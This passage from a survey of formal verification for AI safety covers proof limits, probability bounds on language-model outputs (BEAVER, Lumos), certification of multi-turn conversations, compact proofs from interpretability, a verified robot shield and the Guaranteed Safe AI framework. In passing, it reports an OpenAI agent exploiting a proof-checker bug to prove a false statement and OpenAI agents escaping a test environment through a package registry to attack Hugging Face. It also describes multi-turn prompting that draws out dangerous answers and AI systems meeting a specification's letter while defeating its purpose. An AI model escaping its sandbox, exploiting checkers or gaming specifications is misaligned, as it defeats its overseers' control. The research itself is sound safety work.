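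Kang and Kim also consider how a proof of safety can fail. If the theory T is consistent, any Π₁ statement it proves is true. If the statement were false, T could also prove the violation by following the run step by step, and would contradict itself. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so the consistency of T remains an assumption. The proof checker can also be wrong. Version 4.34.0 of the Lean proof checker fixed three soundness errors, one of which an OpenAI agent had used to prove a false statement.

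The specification and the model of the system can be wrong too. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment through its package registry, a service for fetching software, and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Kang and Kim point out that if someone had proven safety using a model in which the registry only delivers packages, the proof would have been valid and the agents would still have escaped.

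### Restrictions that make the question decidable

The simplest restriction is a limit on the number of steps. Running a program for T steps in a sealed environment shows whether it does anything forbidden in those steps. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right cannot be much faster in the worst case. A program could run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of the verdict, so any checker that finishes well before step T is wrong about that program. The check covers only the first T steps, so the guarantee lapses if the program keeps running. The blockchain Ethereum avoids this problem by limiting the computation in every transaction, but longer computations then cannot finish.

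A limit on a program's memory can give a guarantee for unlimited time. A program with m bits of memory and no new input must return to an earlier state within 2ᵐ steps and then repeat itself forever, so if it has done nothing forbidden by then, it never will. But the number of steps doubles with every extra bit, so running the program for that long is feasible only if m is very small. Pérez-Acle also shows that a checker that is right about every such program needs roughly m bits of memory itself. The limit has to include every file and service that the program can use to store information, and the guarantee lapses if somebody adds storage that the proof does not cover.

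Developers can also restrict which programs they allow. The eBPF verifier, which checks extensions to an operating system's kernel, admits only programs that it can prove safe, so it also rejects some harmless ones. Pérez-Acle measured how many safe machines a very crude rule admits, using all machines of a simple kind with three to five states. The rule rejects any machine that contains the forbidden operation, even if the machine never reaches it. It never admitted an unsafe machine, but it admitted only 71.9 per cent of the safe machines with three states and 47.3 per cent of those with five. A better rule could admit all the safe machines of this kind, because they are finite. For a language that can express every program, any rule that never admits an unsafe program must reject infinitely many safe ones.

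## Language models and agents

A language model whose prompts and answers have a maximum length is a finite system, so a program could in principle answer any question about its outputs. The obstacles to proof are practical and arise because language models lack most of the features that made small networks verifiable.

### What changes with a language model

Size is the most obvious difference. The image transformers in the 2026 verification competition had at most 76,000 parameters, whereas open-weight language models, whose weights anyone can download, often have tens of billions. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) add in *Lumos* that verifiers lose too much precision on models of this size, and that companies keep the weights of their leading models secret. This secrecy hinders only outsiders, since the companies have the weights of their own models.

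Another difficulty is that somebody has to decide which prompts a proof should cover, because few useful properties hold for all prompts. For example, a model that reliably follows the instruction "repeat this sentence" will output almost any sentence for some prompt, so the property "never outputs this address" is false for that model. The number of prompts doesn't by itself rule out a proof. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, but a verifier can cover an enormous set with one calculation.

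Language models usually generate text by random sampling. For each position, the network calculates a score for every token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Exponentials are always positive, so in exact arithmetic every possible text has a probability above zero. If the program draws tokens from these probabilities, no prompt or setting of the weights can guarantee that the model never produces a given text. One can still prove that the probability is small. A guard can also set the probability of certain tokens to zero, which makes some texts impossible whatever the model computes.

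In a conversation, each answer becomes part of the next input. If a model responds safely with a probability of at least p in every turn, whatever came before, a conversation of k turns is safe with a probability of at least pᵏ. For p = 0.99 and 50 turns, this bound is only 60.5 per cent. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) derives tighter bounds by grouping similar stages of a conversation and tracking how the safety margin changes.

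An agent, meaning a language model that can operate other programs, also reads web pages, files and messages written by strangers. A proof about its behaviour needs a formal model of this environment, and the proof no longer applies if the agent encounters something the formal model excludes. Guards avoid part of this problem, but only for policies that can be expressed as rules about the agent's actions.

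Most of what people want from a language model depends on the meaning of its text. In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) accept that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so every evaluation has to use a substitute that a program can compute. They call this substitute an oracle. It accepts or rejects a complete answer, and always gives the same result for the same answer.

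### Bounding the probability of a bad answer

The verifier BEAVER takes one prompt and calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability that the oracle accepts the model's answer. It uses the model's next-token probabilities but doesn't analyse the network that produced them. A larger model therefore makes each step take longer but doesn't make the verification itself more difficult.

Suppose the oracle rejects only the one-word answer "Yes". The bounds start at 0 and 1. One run of the model gives the probabilities of the first word: 0.7 for "No", 0.2 for "Yes" and 0.1 for everything else. A second run shows that the answer ends after "No" with a probability of 0.9, so the complete answer "No" has a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. The oracle accepts it, and the lower bound rises to 0.63. A third run shows that the answer ends after "Yes" with a probability of 0.6, so the complete answer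 "Yes" has a probability of 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The oracle rejects it, and the upper bound falls to 0.88. The gap of 0.25 is the total probability of the answers that BEAVER hasn't finished exploring. Both bounds are correct after every run, so the user can stop at any time.

BEAVER always extends the most probable unfinished answer. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no search extending one unfinished answer per run can resolve everything above a given probability in fewer runs. The search is feasible because probabilities add up to 1, so fewer than 1,000 unfinished answers of any given length can have a probability above 0.001, however large the vocabulary.

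The experiments covered five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Each task had an oracle that accepted or rejected the models' answers. In one task, the models completed C or C++ code, and the oracle was a set of rules for detecting insecure code. In another, they continued a text, and the oracle was Detoxify, a classifier that scores toxicity. Each task had 300 prompts, which combined requests from a safety benchmark with adversarial instructions. A prompt counts as risky if the probability that the oracle accepts the answer is below 90 per cent, and as safe otherwise. If the bounds on this probability don't show which, the prompt remains undecided.

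| Model | Code: risky / safe / open | Toxicity: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

Most of the settled cases are proofs that something is wrong. Sampling whole answers at random and adding up the probabilities of the distinct ones also gives valid bounds. With the same limit on model runs, BEAVER found 1.2 times as many risky prompts for code and 7.6 times as many for toxicity as random sampling did, because drawing a common answer again adds no information. BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt.

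Answers in these two tasks were limited to 32 tokens. If a model would have written more, the oracle judged only the first 32, so later violations didn't count. Longer answers are a serious problem for the method. A 500-token answer in which every token has a probability of 0.98 has a total probability of about 0.00004, well below the threshold of 0.001 at which the search stopped. If every complete answer is that improbable, the bounds can stay at 0 and 1.

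The bounds apply to one set of weights and to the model's own probabilities. They don't cover other sampling settings, such as a lower temperature, which makes likely tokens more likely. A weaker bound can hold after a small change to the model. If the old and new next-token distributions are within a total variation distance η after every possible beginning of an answer, the probability that the oracle accepts changes by at most 32η for answers of up to 32 tokens. For η = 0.001, that is 3.2 percentage points. Developers who retrain a model seldom know such an η, because it has to hold for every possible beginning.

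Wadhwa and colleagues also used BEAVER to test a common way of supervising reasoning models, which is to read the reasoning they write before answering. They sampled reasoning from two models and calculated bounds for the answers that followed. When the reasoning included draft code that passed the oracle, the answer was still risky in 22 per cent of cases for one model and 49 per cent for the other. When the reasoning ended in a decision to refuse a toxic request, the answer was still risky in only 5.8 and 3.0 per cent of cases.

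### From one prompt to a distribution of prompts

A proof about one prompt is of little use to a company with millions of users. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore drew their 300 prompts independently from a larger collection and used the share that were risky to calculate a confidence interval for the share in the whole collection. In a third task, the oracle rejected any answer that contained one of 3,294 email addresses from the archive of the energy company Enron. A prompt was risky if the model revealed an address with a probability above 10 per cent. With 95 per cent confidence, at least 42 per cent of the adversarial prompts were risky for each of the five models.

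Prompts that BEAVER did not resolve counted as not risky. The lower end of the interval is therefore a valid lower bound on the true share of risky prompts, but the upper end is not a valid upper bound, so a low figure would not have shown that a model is safe.

Lumos is a programming language for describing such collections of prompts. The programmer defines a graph whose nodes are, for example, road users, weather conditions or questions, and whose edges connect those that can occur together. A program then picks random parts of the graph and turns each into a prompt. Because it picks them independently and from the same distribution, the usual confidence bounds apply. In one test, Chaudhary and colleagues showed driving scenes to Qwen-VL, a model that accepts images and text. For right turns in the rain, the model gave an unsafe or incorrect response with a probability of at least 90 per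 cent.

They also combined Lumos with BEAVER and found, with 95 per cent confidence, that Qwen3-4B has at least a 24 per cent chance of revealing private email information under adversarial prompts. The 42 per cent above is a share of prompts, so the two figures don't conflict. If 42 per cent of prompts each have a leak probability of just over 10 per cent, the average chance of a leak could be as low as 4.2 per cent. Two correct certificates about the same kind of failure can give very different numbers, so a reader has to check what each one measures.

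Chaudhary and colleagues say that the strongest guarantee attainable for real deployments is statistical certification that treats the model as a black box. Their use of BEAVER qualifies this claim, because it bounds the model's behaviour on each prompt without sampling. But the prompts are still chosen at random, and the result applies only to prompts from the same distribution. *C-SafeGen* (2026) contains a comparable theorem for a model with guardrails. The theorem uses calibration data to bound the risk of a generated answer with a stated confidence.

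### Certifying conversations

In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) introduced C³LLM, which applies the same statistics to whole conversations. The property is that a model never gives a catastrophic response, such as real help with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack. For each of 68 scenarios, the researchers collected 100 questions related to a dangerous request and linked those with similar but not nearly identical meanings. A conversation is a random path through these links. In the version shown below, the path must end at a question close to the dangerous request.

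Another language model, GPT-4o, judged the responses in 50 sampled conversations for each scenario and each way of choosing paths. The table gives the 95 per cent confidence interval for the probability of a catastrophic response, with the median taken over the scenarios.

| Model | Chemical and biological | Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 1.3–16.5% | 0.1–10.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1–10.6% | 19.5–46.7% |
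| gpt-oss-120b | 4.5–24.3% | 30.9–59.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.5–45.7% | 43.2–71.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.9–50.8% | 54.3–81.3% |
| Mistral Large | 43.2–71.8% | 53.3–80.5% |

The intervals are wide because 50 conversations is a small sample. Even a model that never fails in 50 conversations gets an upper bound of 7.1 per cent on its failure rate, a rate that would be unacceptable if failing meant helping with nerve agents. Lower bounds need less data, so the method is much better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. At 95 per cent confidence, about 80 of the study's more than 1,600 intervals could also miss the true value.

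The results also depend on GPT-4o's judgement. If its verdicts differ from those of human experts in at most 5 per cent of conversations, the true rate can lie up to 5 percentage points outside the interval. Wang and colleagues attribute Nova Premier's low rates largely to built-in guardrails that block unsafe content. Amazon makes Nova Premier, and a gift from Amazon Research supported the work. All six models now have successors, to which these intervals don't apply.

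The experiment shows why a certificate for single questions doesn't cover conversations. Models often refused a question on its own but answered it after other questions, sometimes unrelated ones. For DeepSeek-R1, the certified lower bound exceeded the failure rate for single questions by more than 5 percentage points in 157 of the 160 cybercrime tests.

### Shorter proofs from understanding the mechanism

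These methods observe a model's outputs without explaining them. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead used mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out from a network's weights which algorithm it carries out. They tested whether such an explanation could shorten a proof, using small transformers trained to output the largest of several numbers. The property to be proven was a lower bound on accuracy, the share of all possible inputs for which the network is right.

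If the network receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy. If somebody finds that the network works by giving the largest number the most attention and copying it to the output, a proof can instead handle these two steps separately. Comparing how much attention any two numbers receive takes only 64² = 4,096 pairs. The proof must then show that the copying step gives the right answer whenever the largest number receives enough attention.

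The shorter proof usually gives a looser bound. It has to combine the worst case for attention with the worst case for copying, although perhaps no input has both. Interval bounds are loose for the same reason. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and that more faithful explanations led to tighter bounds.

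Their main difficulty was that trained weights never match a tidy algorithm exactly. The differences look like noise, with no pattern that a short proof could use, so the proof has to assume the worst about them at each step, and these assumptions compound. Large language models have dozens of layers, so even a correct explanation of one could lead to a useless bound. Nobody has such an explanation for a whole language model.

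### Proving that a circuit matches the network

A more modest aim is to prove that an explanation of part of a network is faithful. A circuit is a set of components that researchers consider responsible for some behaviour. To find one, they normally replace the other components' outputs with constants and check on sample inputs that the network's output hardly changes. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) requires the circuit's scores to stay within a fixed tolerance of the full network's scores for every input in a neighbourhood.

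To prove this, they join the network and the circuit into one larger network with shared inputs, then use α,β-CROWN to bound the difference between the two sets of scores. Their program starts with the whole network and removes one component at a time, as long as the proof still succeeds.

On CIFAR-10, circuits found by sampling averaged 16 convolutional filters, and only 46.5 per cent were faithful throughout the neighbourhood. The proven circuits averaged 19 filters and were all faithful, but each took about 50 minutes to find, compared with a quarter of a second for sampling. On the other three image datasets, between 9.5 and 27.6 per cent of the sampled circuits were faithful, which shows that an explanation that holds for every tested input can fail very close to those inputs.

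Hadad and colleagues also prove results about how small a circuit is. Suppose one component produces the right answer, a second adds 5 and a third subtracts 5. Removing the second or the third alone breaks the circuit, but removing both doesn't, so a program that tries one removal at a time would keep all three. Hadad and colleagues give conditions under which this cannot happen. The main condition is that the circuit remains faithful even when the other components take any values that a sufficiently large set of inputs could produce.

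The experiments covered only image networks of the kind used in the verification competition. The method cannot by itself let a verifier handle language models, because the joined network is larger than the original. A proof that an explanation of a network is faithful doesn't show that the network's behaviour is good, but it would remove the need to assume that the explanation is accurate in a safety argument that relies on it.

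### A small verified module behind a large robot model

In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) avoid verifying the large model in their robot system, FEARL, which has two parts. A foundation model (a large model trained on broad data) summarises the camera image and the instruction as a list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small network with two layers of 32 neurons then chooses the action from this list and readings from safety sensors, such as the distances measured by a laser scanner.

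Only the small network needs a proof. A typical property is that the robot doesn't drive forward when the scanner detects an obstacle close ahead. The property has to hold for every list of numbers that the foundation model could send, so the certificate remains valid even if that model hallucinates or a developer replaces it. Where the verifier cannot certify the small network, a shield checks the network's actions during operation.

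The verifier certified 99.4 per cent of the input domain for a simple two-dimensional task, 78.9 per cent for indoor navigation and 82.7 per cent for outdoor navigation. With the shield, no simulated robot violated the safety rules. The share of successful runs fell by about two percentage points in both navigation tasks. In a version of the indoor task with an off-the-shelf robot model, it fell by 12 points, from 80.1 to 68.2 per cent.

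The certificate is probabilistic. With 99.99 per cent confidence, the small network chooses a forbidden action on at most 0.5 per cent of the certified volume. A robot doesn't visit all inputs equally often, so a theorem by Corsi and colleagues bounds its violation rate by multiplying this figure by how strongly its visits are concentrated. If the indoor robot spent its time evenly within 1 per cent of the input domain, the bound would be 0.005 × 100 × 0.789, or about 39 per cent. The observed rate was zero, much lower than the theorem guarantees.

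The system also ran on a real robot, with a certificate for 77.1 per cent of the domain. The robot reached its goal in 61.1 per cent of 18 runs and never collided. Without the shield, it succeeded equally often but collided in 27.8 per cent of runs. Eighteen runs without a collision show only that the collision rate is below about 15 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

Corsi and colleagues state that the guarantee requires properly calibrated sensors. The sensors must also detect every relevant obstacle. In the indoor simulation, the scanner has 11 beams across 180 degrees, so neighbouring beams are about 31 centimetres apart at a distance of one metre. A chair leg could stand between them, and no property of the small network would help the robot detect it. The method also doesn't cover rules that depend on recognising objects. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a rule that a robot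 shouldn't put a glass cup near the edge of a table.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed a general framework for such proofs in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

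ARIA, a British government research funding agency, started its Safeguarded AI programme to develop this approach. In Li and colleagues' terms, the verifier establishes an abstract guarantee, and the assumption connecting that guarantee to reality is that the world model is accurate. The vancomycin proof already has this form on a small scale, with a model of the body as its world model.

Critics doubt that anybody can write an adequate model of the world for a general AI system. The effects of a chatbot's advice depend on what its readers believe and do, which no equations predict. Dalrymple and colleagues treat the quality of each component as a matter of degree, which supports a more limited claim. A world model for a power grid or a warehouse doesn't have to describe everything, and it can include several possible outcomes where the true one is unknown.

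This reply works for a warehouse but much less well for text. No answer can be proven harmless in a model where readers can do anything after reading it. If the model restricts what readers can do, somebody has to justify the restriction.

Another criticism is that nobody can define harm formally. Chaudhary and colleagues note that desirable properties often come from human ethics, which isn't formal. A developer can avoid the problem by specifying particular harms, such as a collision or an excessive dose. Every successful proof so far has worked this way, but the guarantee doesn't cover harms that nobody listed. An AI system that can take many different actions has more ways to cause unlisted harm than a valve does.

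The last main criticism is that a proof about a model is not a proof about physical reality. The same is true of engineers' calculations for bridges, which are still useful. Engineers can test the model, add safety margins and watch for signs that it no longer fits. If measurements differ from its predictions, a conventional program can switch to a safe fallback. But unlike a bridge, a capable AI system that pursues a goal might find an action whose effects the world model omits, as the OpenAI agents did when they escaped through a package registry. Though random errors in a model may seldom matter, a system that searches widely is likely to find the ones that do.

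The framework seems to describe correctly what a guarantee requires, and it seems feasible for systems with a narrow task and a well-understood environment. For a general assistant, the first two components don't exist, and improving the verifier would not create them.

### When AI systems write the proofs

AI systems can considerably reduce the work of verification. Claude Code, for example, wrote the verifier Vibecheck. AI systems can also search for the lemmas and invariants that a long proof needs, which used to take experts months or years. As with a verifier's certificate, people need to trust only the small program that checks the proof, not the system that found it.

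Making proofs easier to produce will help most with conventional programs, such as guards, permission systems and the software that runs a network. These programs have precise specifications, and they often lacked proofs only because writing them took too much work. But some true properties of a large language model's weights may have no short proof for an AI system to find. Tests with BEAVER and C³LLM also indicate that much of what people would like to prove about today's language models is false, and therefore can't be proven.

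Somebody must still judge whether the specification describes what people need. This matters more when an AI system writes both the program and the proof, because it may find the easiest way to satisfy the specification as written. For example, the easiest way to meet the limit on vancomycin would be to write a controller that gives almost none of the drug.

AI systems could also help by drafting specifications, translating them into plain language or looking for the worst behaviour that a specification still permits. A doctor who sees that a dosing rule allows a dose of zero will probably notice that it needs a lower limit. But this depends on the doctor's judgement that zero is wrong, which no proof can replace. If a second AI system made that judgement instead, the guarantee would depend on an unproven assumption about that system.

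Specifications are easiest to judge when they concern a few concrete actions. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields ranked "formal verification of security properties" ninth in importance among areas of work. The paper's description of this area includes mechanisms that provably prevent specific dangerous actions, such as the unauthorised removal of data. Engineers can state such a property in terms of network connections and permissions, and prove that ordinary software satisfies it without knowing what the language model behind that software will write.
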